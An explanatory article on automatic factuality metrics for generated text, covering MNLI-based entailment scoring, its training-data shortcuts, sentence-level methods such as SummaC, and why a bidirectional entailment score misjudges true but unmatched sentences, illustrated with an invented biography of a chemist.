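# Entailment scores and named-entity coverage as automatic measures of factuality in generated text

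## Truth, support, agreement and completeness

Factuality evaluation measures how much of a machine-written text is true. The direct method is for people to check every statement, but this is slow, so researchers often report automatic scores instead. Two of the easiest to compute compare the output with a reference, which is a human-written text on the same subject. The bidirectional entailment score is the share of generated sentences that match some reference sentence, meaning that each implies the other. A model trained on MNLI, a crowd-written dataset of labelled sentence pairs, classifies the pairs. Named-entity coverage is the share of the reference's names of people, places, organisations and other entities that also appear in the output. Papers have offered both scores as evidence that a text is factual. But researchers use "factual" for several different standards, and a text can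 meet one without meeting another.

Automatic scores are appealing because human checking is expensive. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about $4 to check each short machine-written biography, and put the cost of checking 6,500 biographies at $26,000. Answers to open questions cost more to check. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three annotators check 1,913 claims from model answers about rumours on Japanese social media, at roughly $7.50 a claim. The average answer held 11.3 claims, so each answer cost about $85. By contrast, *SummaC* (2021), a study of ways to catch errors in summaries, reports that a simple comparison of names processed 55,900 documents a minute on one graphics card, and an MNLI entailment model processed 6,200.

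Language models have since made it cheap to evaluate text too. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), marking errors in a thousand outputs cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini. Automatic labels for *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual test set for detecting false claims, cost around $50, though the paper still describes human annotation as the gold standard. A label's low cost does not establish what it measures, whether a person or a model assigns it.

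### A small example

Mira Holt is an invented chemist. The reference text about her has four sentences:

- R1: "Mira Holt was born in Chicago in 1968."
- R2: "She studied chemistry at Northwestern University."
- R3: "In 1999 she joined Argonne National Laboratory."
- R4: "She won the Garvan-Olin Medal in 2010."

The generated text also has four:

- G1: "Mira Holt was born in Chicago."
- G2: "She studied chemistry at Northwestern University."
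- G3: "Holt left Argonne National Laboratory in 1999."
- G4: "She has two daughters."

G1 and G2 are true. G3 is false, because 1999 is the year Holt arrived at the laboratory. G4 is true, although the reference doesn't mention her family. Three of the four generated sentences are true. These labels are stipulated; no model wrote or judged the sentences.

### Four standards

**Truth.** A statement is factual if it is true of the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this standard needs an authority outside the system, and that people may dispute the authority. The standard also needs a date. In one *HalluLens* example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, which was right when the data ended but wrong a year later, after the Paris games. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their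 questions could change over time, so they attached a date to every label. Even then, with up to ten vetted web pages per claim, 29% of the claims received the label "not enough information".

**Support.** Many evaluations test only whether a statement is faithful, meaning that it is supported by the source document or data the system had to write from. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) distinguished faithfulness from factuality in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They called unsupported material "hallucination", which is intrinsic if it misrepresents something in the document and extrinsic if it adds something the document lacks.

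An extrinsic addition can be true. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, describe an article that refers only to "Mr Juncker" and a summary that calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are correct, but the article doesn't support them. A faithful answer can also be false. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, so the true answer, "Paris", is unfaithful to the document, and "Mars" would be faithful but false.

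How often unsupported content is true seems to depend on the system. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, which would make lack of support a decent sign of falsehood. But when Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 names, dates and numbers in summaries by BART, a later model, they found 441 that were unsupported but true and 421 that were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. The two studies counted different things (whole spans of text in one, single entities in the other), so the difference in results is not purely due to better models. Still, readers could infer almost nothing about whether a name, date or number in BART's summaries was true from its absence from the article.

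Some annotation schemes separate truth from support. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) has a separate class, "Out-Dependent", for sentences that outside knowledge supports but the document does not. Much of the literature is less careful. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of twelve automatic metrics, uses "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" as synonyms for supported by the given text, on the grounds that real-world truth depends on what the judge knows and believes. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) keeps Maynez and colleagues' distinction but notes that other authors treat the source itself as the "fact". In papers on summarisation, "factual consistency" usually means support by the source.

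**Agreement with a reference.** The system receives the source but never the reference, and the two can contain different information even when they concern the same event. Journalists wrote the reference summaries in the BBC data as introductions to their articles, and according to Maynez and colleagues these often contain true details that the article lacks. For example, one machine summary of an article on the London mayoral race gives the year of the election as "2016". The year agrees with the reference but has no support in the source, which never mentions it.

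Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, give exact definitions for the case of short answers to questions. Let $R$ be the reference answers, and let $R \models c$ mean that $R$ provides enough evidence for a claim $c$. An answer fails the agreement standard (their name for it is reference faithfulness) when

$$\text{some claim } c \text{ in the answer has } R \not\models c .$$

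It fails the truth standard when

$$\text{some claim } c \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or } c \text{ is specific and false.}$$

The definitions lead to the same verdict on a correct answer alone, a correct answer with a false detail added, and an answer that contradicts the reference. They differ on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks. G4 is such a detail. R1 to R4 neither support nor contradict its mention of the two daughters.

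This one case can outnumber all the others. Valjakka and colleagues took 900 answers from three small language models, had a person label each as right or wrong, and then ran an entailment model that flagged every answer the reference did not entail. By their counts, it flagged 468 of the 499 right answers and missed only 6 of the 401 wrong ones. Additions seem to cause much of this, at least for language-model judges given a similarly strict instruction. When the researchers removed the extra material from the answers, the share of right answers that these judges flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. The references were very short, though, and a full biography would omit fewer true statements.

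A generated claim can also agree with its reference and still be false, if the reference is wrong. Min and colleagues describe a Wikipedia article whose prose says the film *Kick* won its director "various" debut awards, while a table in the same article lists one. A generated biography repeated the mistake from the prose.

**Completeness.** A text is complete relative to a reference if it conveys everything the reference does. G1 on its own is true and agrees with R1, but as a biography of Holt it omits nearly everything, including the year of her birth. A text that copied all four reference sentences and then added G3 would be complete but partly false. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, argue that in sensitive fields an omission can do as much harm as an error. Because nobody can list every fact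 a good answer ought to contain, they choose a fixed set of background texts and measure the answer against the relevant facts in those, so the quality of the result depends on which texts are chosen.

### Precision and recall over facts

Two ratios turn these standards into numbers. Both start by splitting text into atomic claims, short statements that carry one checkable fact each. In the version of Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, $C$ is the set of claims in the generated text and $F$ is the set of facts it should include:

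$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{claims in } C \text{ that the evidence supports}}{|C|}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{facts in } F \text{ that the generated text conveys}}{|F|}$$

Recall measures completeness. Precision measures truth, support or agreement, depending on what the checker uses as evidence. If each generated sentence about Holt counts as one claim, precision is 3/4 when the claims are checked against the world and 2/4 when they are checked against the reference, because G4 then counts as a failure. The reference contains five facts if the place and year of birth count separately and each of the other sentences counts as one fact. The generated text conveys two of them, the birthplace and the degree subject with its university, so recall is 2/5.

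Measuring only precision favors systems that say little. A system that wrote only G2 would score 1 on precision and 1/5 on recall. Min and colleagues' FActScore measures precision against Wikipedia, and they acknowledge that a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts or declining to answer. ChatGPT declined 14% of their requests for biographies, and its score averages only the answers it gave.

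Measuring recall also requires choosing $F$, which is difficult. One shortcut sets a target number of facts $K$ and computes $\min(S/K, 1)$, where $S$ is the number of supported facts in the answer. Dejl and colleagues object that $K$ is hard to choose and that the result does not identify what is missing. For example, an answer could make up for omitting Holt's medal by including extra facts about her daughters. Jafari and colleagues instead extract the facts from retrieved documents and, in one version, weight each fact by its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic.

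They conclude that current models do better on precision than on recall. Their unweighted results support this for biographies and for a mixed set of long-form prompts, where GPT-4o-mini reached 33.4% precision and 7.2% recall. On a third set, LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Precision on biographies was only 6% to 14%, but the retrieved passages neither confirmed nor contradicted most of the failed claims. The low precision therefore reflects both false claims and true ones that were missing from the evidence.

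### Comparing a score with human judges

To find out whether an automatic score is any good, researchers compare it with human labels. Three statistics do most of this work.

**Correlation** runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the score rises with the human rating. It needs no cut-off between good and bad, and it works with ratings on a five-point scale. Its meaning depends on the unit being compared. System-level correlation uses one average per system and shows whether the score ranks the better system higher, while item-level correlation uses single texts. *TRUE* notes that system-level figures are little help in judging whether a metric can pick out one bad text, since errors on individual texts can cancel in the averages.

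**ROC AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to single texts with yes-or-no labels. The curve plots the share of positive items a score catches against the share of negative items it wrongly flags, as the cut-off moves. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (Opitz, 2024, *Schroedinger's Threshold*). A perfect score has an AUC of 1 and a random one 0.5. If three true sentences score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and one false sentence scores 0.5, the true sentence scores higher in two of the three pairs, so the AUC is 0.67.

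Filtering real text requires a cut-off, but AUC is calculated without choosing one. Opitz set each metric's cut-off on other datasets and then measured accuracy. The entailment model with the best average AUC (81.5%) reached 74.0% accuracy. A method based on question answering was the most accurate.

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of two success rates, one for each label:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

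Here $TP$ and $TN$ are the positive and negative items that the metric labels correctly, $FN$ the positives it misses and $FP$ the negatives it wrongly flags. *SummaC* uses this measure because the share of positive items in its six datasets ranges from 6% to 91%. On the dataset with 91% positives, labelling every item positive would give 91% plain accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy. In Valjakka and colleagues' experiment, the entailment check caught 98.5% of the wrong answers but passed 6.2% of the right ones, for a balanced accuracy of 52%, about the same as random guessing.

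## What an entailment model trained on MNLI decides

An entailment model takes two pieces of text, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the pair is neutral. This task is called natural language inference (NLI). A model learns the boundaries between these classes from labelled examples, and the models used in factuality research are usually trained on the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI).

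### How crowdworkers wrote the dataset

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took premises from ten kinds of American English, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government documents, fiction and the 9/11 Commission's report. They showed each premise to a crowdworker and asked for three sentences about the situation it described: one definitely correct (entailment), one that might be correct (neutral) and one definitely incorrect (contradiction). They told workers to use only the premise and what they knew about the world. "Entailment" in MNLI therefore means what an ordinary reader would accept as following from the premise, a looser standard than logical proof.

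For example, one premise is that a controller at Boston Center received a third transmission from American 11 at 8:34. The entailed hypothesis leaves out the time and changes "received" to "got". Another premise, "I am a lacto-vegetarian", is paired with the neutral hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". One of the four people who checked that pair thought the premise entailed the hypothesis.

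MNLI has 392,702 training pairs, plus 20,000 for development and 20,000 for testing. Premises average 22.3 words, and hypotheses tend to be shorter. Five of the ten genres appear only in the development and test sets, so researchers can measure how well a model performs on genres missing from the training set.

The three labels are about equally common in MNLI because each worker wrote one sentence of each kind. The mix is very different when a factuality metric compares every generated sentence with every reference sentence. Most of those pairs concern different facts and should come out neutral, as should at least 13 of the 16 pairs in the Holt example.

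Williams and colleagues collected four more labels for each development and test pair and took the majority of the five. All five labels agreed on 58.2% of the pairs, and 88.7% of individual labels matched the majority. The training pairs were not checked this way, so each has only the label its writer intended.

### From a pair of sentences to a label

A typical model of this kind is roberta-large-mnli. It starts from RoBERTa, a language model that Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019, *RoBERTa*) trained to guess hidden words in 160 GB of English text. Its developers then fine-tuned it, training it further on MNLI pairs to predict their labels. According to Microsoft Azure's *roberta-large-mnli* page, it labels 90.2% of MNLI's development pairs correctly.

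To label a new pair, software first breaks both sentences into tokens (words or parts of words) and joins them into one sequence, with special markers around and between them. The sequence can hold at most 512 tokens. The network processes the whole sequence together, so its representation of a word in the hypothesis can draw on every word in the premise. An output layer then produces one number for each label, $z_E$, $z_N$ and $z_C$, and converts these into probabilities that add up to 1:

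$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_N} + e^{z_C}}, \qquad k \in \{E, N, C\}$$

The usual decision rule picks the label with the highest probability. The sample code on PyTorch's *RoBERTa* page does this with the premise "Roberta is a heavily optimized version of BERT." The model returns entailment for the hypothesis "Roberta is based on BERT" and contradiction for "Roberta is not very optimized".

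Another rule counts a pair as entailed only if $p_E$ reaches a threshold. If the probabilities are 0.45 for entailment, 0.40 for neutral and 0.15 for contradiction, the first rule returns entailment, but a threshold of 0.5 rejects the pair. Such cases are rare. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tried both rules and found little difference, because its models almost always gave a single label more than half of the probability. Other thresholds can matter more. *SummaC* sets a separate one for each of its six datasets, using held-out examples. A paper that reports the share of entailed sentences should therefore state its rule.

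The order of the two sentences also matters. "Mira Holt was born in Chicago in 1968" (R1) entails "Mira Holt was born in Chicago" (G1), but G1 doesn't entail R1, because G1 omits the year. The bidirectional entailment score requires entailment in both directions.

### Labels and truth

Each of the three labels describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise, not whether the hypothesis is true. A neutral label means only that the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. A correct model would label G4, the sentence about Holt's daughters, neutral against all four reference sentences, even though G4 is true.

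Entailment doesn't establish truth either if the premise is wrong, as with the Wikipedia article on *Kick*. Comparing sentence pairs adds another risk because the sentences lose their context. If the reference also covered Holt's sister, it might say of her, "She studied physics at Purdue." A generated biography could use the same sentence about Holt. The model should return entailment because the two sentences are identical, even though the claim about Holt is false.

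Contradiction is harder to define. Williams and colleagues discuss a pair of sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific Ocean and the other about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they are about the same boat, and are neutral if they aren't. The researchers expected such cases to cause serious disagreement, but after some trial and error with the instructions, their annotators agreed about as often as those for an earlier dataset of image captions. Asking people for a sentence that is "definitely incorrect" about the situation probably encourages them to assume that both sentences describe the same event.

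The Holt example contains a similar case. In R3 she joins Argonne in 1999, and in G3 she leaves in 1999. Strictly, the pair is neutral, because she could have done both in one year, but many readers would call it a contradiction, and a model trained on MNLI might too. The choice of label affects a score that treats contradictions as errors and ignores neutral sentences, but not one that counts only entailed sentences.

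### Shortcuts in the training data

A model can get many MNLI labels right without comparing the two sentences. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 53.9% of the test pairs from genres seen in training and 52.3% of those from other genres. Always guessing the most common label would have been right about 35% of the time.

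The classifier succeeded because crowdworkers worded each type of sentence in predictable ways. They often negated something to write a contradiction quickly, so "no", "never" and "nothing" predict the contradiction label. They made neutral sentences by adding reasons or details, with words such as "because" and "popular". For entailed sentences, they often chose vaguer words, such as "some" and "various".

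Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. In familiar genres, the best of three full NLI models scored 87.6% on the easy pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. Some of that gap may exist because the easy pairs are simpler in other ways, but it suggests that the models used the same cues as the classifier even when they had the premise. If so, the wording of a generated sentence can affect its label whatever the reference contains. "Holt never worked in industry" might get a higher contradiction score simply because it includes "never".

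Word overlap is another shortcut, and it is especially relevant to factuality because two texts about the same person share many words. McCoy and colleagues built a dataset called HANS to test whether models rely on it. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. In half of the pairs, the hypothesis follows from the premise. In the other half it doesn't, even though all its words come from the premise. The table gives an example non-entailed pair for each of three faulty assumptions, with the accuracy of BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, after training on MNLI.

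| Faulty assumption | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow | Accuracy on entailed pairs | Accuracy on non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from the premise's words follows | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Any unbroken stretch of the premise follows | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Any complete grammatical unit of the premise follows | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

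Chance on HANS is 50%, and the same BERT model scored 84% on MNLI. It misclassified every HANS pair in which the subject and object had swapped places. The somewhat awkward sentences don't explain the pattern, since crowdworkers scored 76% overall and did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, and three linguists averaged 97%.

Few MNLI training examples contradict the shortcut. Among the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 labeled as entailment and 261 with another label. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100%, and its MNLI accuracy hardly changed. But the improvement didn't always extend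 to new sentence types. When they left entailed passive sentences out of the added pairs, BERT got none of the passive ones right.

### Do newer models still use them?

In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT trained on MNLI in the ordinary way still scored only 9.5% on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs, compared with 84.6% on MNLI. A training method designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts raised the HANS score to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs. Evidence about overlap in newer models is more limited. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, scored 52.3% on HANS when prompted with a few examples. An overall score so close to chance could come from calling almost everything entailed or from guessing, so it doesn't show which shortcut, if any, the model used.

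There is better evidence about cues in the wording. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models and several older fine-tuned ones. They deleted every noun, names included, from both sentences and measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy survived:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{accuracy without nouns} - \text{chance}}{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

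A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MNLI kept 72%, so it still labelled more than 70% of the pairs without nouns correctly. Seven of the language models answered without a reasoning step and kept between 36% and 70%. The researchers repeated the test on ANLI, a dataset from *Adversarial NLI* (2019) whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues. On ANLI, the same seven models kept only 14% to 29%, and a larger RoBERTa kept 24%. The eighth language model, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers. It kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but the researchers tested it on only 400 items per task.

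Models might do well on damaged MNLI pairs because the originals were in their training data. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write new hypotheses, which volunteers checked. Some pairs imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%).

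With the nouns in place, the eight models labelled 93% to 98% of the cue-free pairs correctly. So current language models can often judge entailment without the cues, but they benefit from having them. A single volunteer checked most of the new pairs, and the two sets also differed in length, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A high MNLI score doesn't distinguish the ability to judge entailment from the ability to use cues. Having language models write the training data doesn't help, because they leave cues as well. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers that received only the hypotheses also scored well on pairs written by language models.

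### From sentence pairs to whole documents

Even a model that handles single sentences well may do poorly on a document. MNLI premises average 22 words, whereas the news articles in one of the *SummaC* datasets average 33 sentences. A long article can exceed the 512-token limit, and in a shorter one the model must still find the relevant sentence among many others. In one example from *SummaC*, the document has only four sentences, none of which supports the last of the summary's three sentences. Given the full document and the full summary, the model assigned entailment a probability of 0.91.

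The obvious remedy is to compare sentences. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, used this approach to choose among several machine-written summaries of the same news article. For a document $D$ and a summary with sentences $s_1, \ldots, s_n$, their score was

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{d \in D} \, p_E(d, s_j)$$

where $p_E(d, s_j)$ is the probability that document sentence $d$ entails summary sentence $s_j$. They took the maximum because one supporting sentence is enough, and the average because every summary sentence needs support.

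The test used 107 articles, each with at least one correct and one incorrect summary among five candidates. The summarisation system's own first choice was incorrect 42.1% of the time. Choosing by entailment score reduced this to 28.0% with BERT trained on MNLI, but raised it to 45.8% with an older MNLI-trained model and to 51.4% with a model trained on SNLI, a dataset of image captions. The SNLI model did slightly worse than choosing at random.

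They also tried ESIM, another SNLI-trained model, on 100 new articles. It had reduced errors slightly in the first test, but here the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. The change is small (11 summaries improved and 14 got worse), but it is often cited as evidence that entailment scores can make summaries worse. The researchers didn't have their BERT model available for this test, so the result shows little about what a stronger model would have done.

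BERT still made mistakes that people would easily notice. One article reported that a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection a day after his death. An incorrect summary said the house was "built for inspection", and BERT gave this a 96% probability of entailment, against 99% for a correct summary. The incorrect summary rearranges the article's words, much like the HANS pairs. In a separate test on 373 pairs of summary sentences, BERT ranked the incorrect sentence higher 35.9% of the time, while people chose it 16.1% of the time.

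*SummaC* revived the idea with stronger models and a benchmark of six datasets. It attributes earlier failures to feeding whole documents to models built for sentences. This mismatch can't explain the results of Falke and colleagues, who already compared single sentences. Weak models are a better explanation. The simpler of the two *SummaC* methods uses the same formula as Falke and colleagues. With it, the SNLI-trained model that had done worse than random choice reached 56.9% balanced accuracy on the benchmark, and a BERT-sized model trained on MNLI reached 69.5%.

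Suppose that R1, R2 and R3 form a short source document about Holt, and that a summary consists of G1 and G4. With invented probabilities, the entailment scores might be:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 0.97 & 0.02 \\ 0.01 & 0.03 \\ 0.01 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is a source sentence and each column a summary sentence. The largest value in the first column is 0.97, because R1 supports G1. The largest in the second is 0.03, because no source sentence supports G4. The summary's score is the average of the two, 0.50. If the summary also contained G2, with a maximum of 0.98, the score would rise to 0.66, although G4 would still have no support. The column maxima are therefore more useful than the final score for finding unsupported sentences.

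This method averaged 72.1% balanced accuracy over the six datasets with its best entailment model. An MNLI model given whole documents scored 61.3%, and the best earlier method, which generated questions and compared answers, scored 69.4%. A second version of *SummaC* replaced the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all the scores in a column, and it reached 74.4%, the highest score at the time.

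Splitting the text accounts for only part of this gain. For a model trained on MNLI alone, splitting whole texts into sentence pairs raised accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. But the best model had also trained on VitaminC, a dataset that pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and it scored 72.1% with or without splitting. More suitable training data raised accuracy on whole texts about as much as splitting did.

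Splitting also creates a problem because some true sentences combine facts from several places in the source. "Holt, a Northwestern chemistry student, later joined Argonne" draws on both R2 and R3, and neither entails it alone. Grouping the source into two-sentence blocks raised the MNLI-only model's accuracy slightly, from 70.3% to 71.2%. But the blocks are fixed, with sentences 1 and 2 in the first and 3 and 4 in the second, so R2 and R3 would still be in different blocks.

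## Entailment in both directions as a test of factuality

The bidirectional entailment score compares every generated sentence with every reference sentence, in both orders. Let $G$ be the set of generated sentences and $R$ the set of reference sentences, and let $a \models b$ mean that $a$ entails $b$. The score is

$$B = \frac{|\{\,g \in G : r \models g \text{ and } g \models r \text{ for some } r \in R\,\}|}{|G|}$$

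Both entailments must hold for the same reference sentence. The Holt texts have four sentences each, so the entailment model makes 32 judgements, two for each of the 16 pairs. Reference sentences without a match don't lower the score.

### The argument for the score

Fan and Gardent (2022), in *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies*, used this score on machine-written biographies and described it as a "high level proxy for quantifying a form of factuality". The reason they give is that two sentences that entail each other are semantically equivalent. Spelled out, the argument presumably runs like this:

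1. Two sentences that entail each other mean the same thing.
2. A sentence that means the same as a true reference sentence is true.
3. So the share of generated sentences with such a match measures how factual the text is.

Steps 1 and 2 are reasonable. Sentences that entail each other are true in the same circumstances, and that is enough for the argument. In practice, the labels come from a model that learned MNLI's everyday standard of entailment and the shortcuts in its data, so a match is evidence of truth but does not prove it.

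Step 3 doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2, which support inferring that a matched sentence is true but don't support any inference about unmatched sentences. The score gives an unmatched sentence the same zero as a false one, so it measures factuality only if unmatched sentences are usually false.

If a true reference sentence $r$ entails $g$, then $g$ is true, whether or not $g$ also entails $r$. Entailment from $g$ to $r$ tests completeness, that is, whether $g$ conveys everything in $r$. A sentence can therefore fail the two-way test because it is false, because the reference doesn't cover it, or because it leaves out a detail, and the score doesn't distinguish these cases.

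Suppose that the reference is entirely true and the entailment model makes no mistakes. Every matched sentence is then true, and

$$B = T \times m$$

where $T$ is the share of generated sentences that are true and $m$ is the share of those true sentences that have a match. $B$ can never exceed $T$, so under these ideal conditions it is a lower bound on the share of true sentences.

Even when the score is used only to rank systems, it can put them in the wrong order, because $m$ varies with which facts a system selects, how much detail it gives and where it ends its sentences. A system with $T = 0.9$ and $m = 0.2$ scores 0.18, while one with $T = 0.6$ and $m = 0.4$ scores 0.24, although it makes four times as many false statements.

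### True sentences without a match

The table compares possible sentences about Holt with the reference. We assume readers can tell that "she" means Holt. For the last row only, we suppose that she really won her medal in 2011 and that R4 has the wrong year.

| Case | Generated text | Does the reference sentence entail it? | Does it entail the reference sentence? | Match? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
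| Less specific | Holt was born in Chicago. | Yes (R1) | No | No | Yes |
| More specific | She won the Garvan-Olin Medal in March 2010. | No (R4) | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Merged | Holt studied chemistry at Northwestern University and joined Argonne National Laboratory in 1999. | No (R2 or R3 alone) | Yes (both) | No | Yes |
| Split | Holt was born in Chicago. / Holt was born in 1968. | Yes (R1 entails both) | No (neither alone) | No | Yes |
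| True addition | She has two daughters. | No | No | No | Yes |
| Copied error | She won the Garvan-Olin Medal in 2010. | Yes (R4) | Yes | Yes | No |

The merged and split cases show that the score depends on punctuation as well as content. A system might rewrite the whole reference as two sentences, one with Holt's birth and degree and one with her job and medal. This text would contain exactly the facts in the reference but score 0, while a copy of the reference would score 1.

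A generated sentence that is more specific than the reference may be true or false, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. If the sentence says March and the reference gives no month, for example, the reference can't confirm or rule out March. Fan and Gardent had a similar problem with human annotators, who compared texts sentence by sentence. If the generated text gave a person's city and year of birth and the reference gave only the city, the annotators counted the whole sentence as information missing from the reference.

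Pronouns cause both missed matches and false ones. G2 and R2 are identical, so they match. But if G2 began with "Holt" instead of "She", a strict reader with only the two sentences could not tell that they were about the same person, and neither would entail the other. A model trained on MNLI may well treat "She" as Holt, which would produce the correct match here but also allows false matches, as in the earlier example of Holt's sister. Software could reduce both problems by replacing pronouns with names before the comparison, as long as the names were correct.

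Errors in the reference, like the one about *Kick*, make step 2 unreliable. In the last row of the table, the wrong year counts as a match, and the correct year, 2011, would not.

Tests on other sentence pairs also suggest that mutual entailment, as judged by a model, is a poor guide to what people consider equivalent. *RAMBLA* (Bolton, Poyiadzi and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods of checking whether a biomedical answer means the same as a correct one, using two datasets of labelled pairs. It reported F1, an average of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1. An MNLI model that required entailment in both directions scored between 0.20 and 0.30, while a language-model judge scored between 0.66 and 0.81.

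Part of that gap comes from the labels. One of the datasets, SICK, marks entailment in a single direction, so a two-way test should reject some of its positive pairs. But the other dataset, MRPC, marks paraphrases, and the gap there was nearly as wide (0.21 against 0.66 on the test set). A rule that required entailment in one direction and a neutral label in the other did about as badly, at 0.22 to 0.25. The strictness of the two-way rule is therefore probably not the only cause.

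### Scoring the Mira Holt text

In the original Holt text, only G2 has a match. G1 leaves out the year of birth, and the reference supports neither G3 nor G4. The bidirectional score is therefore 1/4. The one-way entailment ratio, measured against the whole reference, is 2/4, because it also counts G1. The share of true sentences is 3/4.

The next table shows how the three figures respond to changes in the text. Each row makes one change to the original.

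| Version of the generated text | Bidirectional score | One-way ratio | True sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| G3 corrected from "left" to "joined" | 2/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| "In 1968" added to G1 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| G4 deleted | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Correcting the false sentence makes the text entirely true but raises the bidirectional score only from 25% to 50%. Adding a year to G1, which was already true, brings the same increase. Deleting G4, a true sentence, raises the score from 25% to 33% but lowers the share of true sentences from 75% to 67%. A developer who saw only the bidirectional score could not tell which of these changes had made the text more accurate.

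The one-way ratio avoids the problem with G1, and it handles merged sentences because it uses the whole reference. But it still counts G4 as a failure, and deleting G4 still raises the score. Dropping the second direction makes the score a better measure of how well the reference supports the text, but the reference still doesn't contain every true fact about Holt.

### Two directions, two kinds of error

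Checking both directions makes more sense when the input is a complete list of what the text should contain. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) applies this test to systems that turn structured data into prose. A correct output must state all the facts in the input and no others. Dušek and Kasner used roberta-large-mnli without further training and counted a check as passed if entailment was the most probable of the three labels.

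In one example, the input contains two facts about a venue called Blue Spice, that it is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. Simple templates turn these facts into sentences. The generated text being tested is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

To find omissions, the method takes the generated text as the premise and each fact in turn as the hypothesis. The entailment probability is 0.97 for the location and 0.04 for the pub, so the text has omitted the pub. To find hallucinations, the method joins all the facts into one premise and takes the whole text as the hypothesis. The entailment probability is 0.11 because the text mentions children and the facts don't, so the text also contains a hallucination.

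The model labelled both failures as contradictions. The correct label is neutral, because a pub can welcome children and a text about children need not mention pubs. The mistake doesn't affect the result here because the method only depends on whether entailment scored highest.

Unlike the bidirectional score, Dušek and Kasner's method keeps the two results apart, so a developer can see whether a system leaves things out or makes things up. It also compares each fact with the whole text, and the whole text with all the facts, so it matters much less where the sentences end. Under this method, the Holt text has two unsupported sentences (G3 and G4) and does not fully convey three reference sentences (R1, R3 and R4). The missing birth year now appears as an omission and no longer counts against the truth of G1.

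The researchers tested the method on two datasets. One of them, E2E, contains descriptions of restaurants, and 21 systems each generated 630 texts for it. Crowdworkers' judgements of accuracy on this dataset had proved unreliable, so the researchers compared the entailment method with a script that used handwritten patterns for each attribute. The two agreed on whether a text was correct for 93.3% of outputs. When the method also had to identify the kind of error, agreement was 91.1%.

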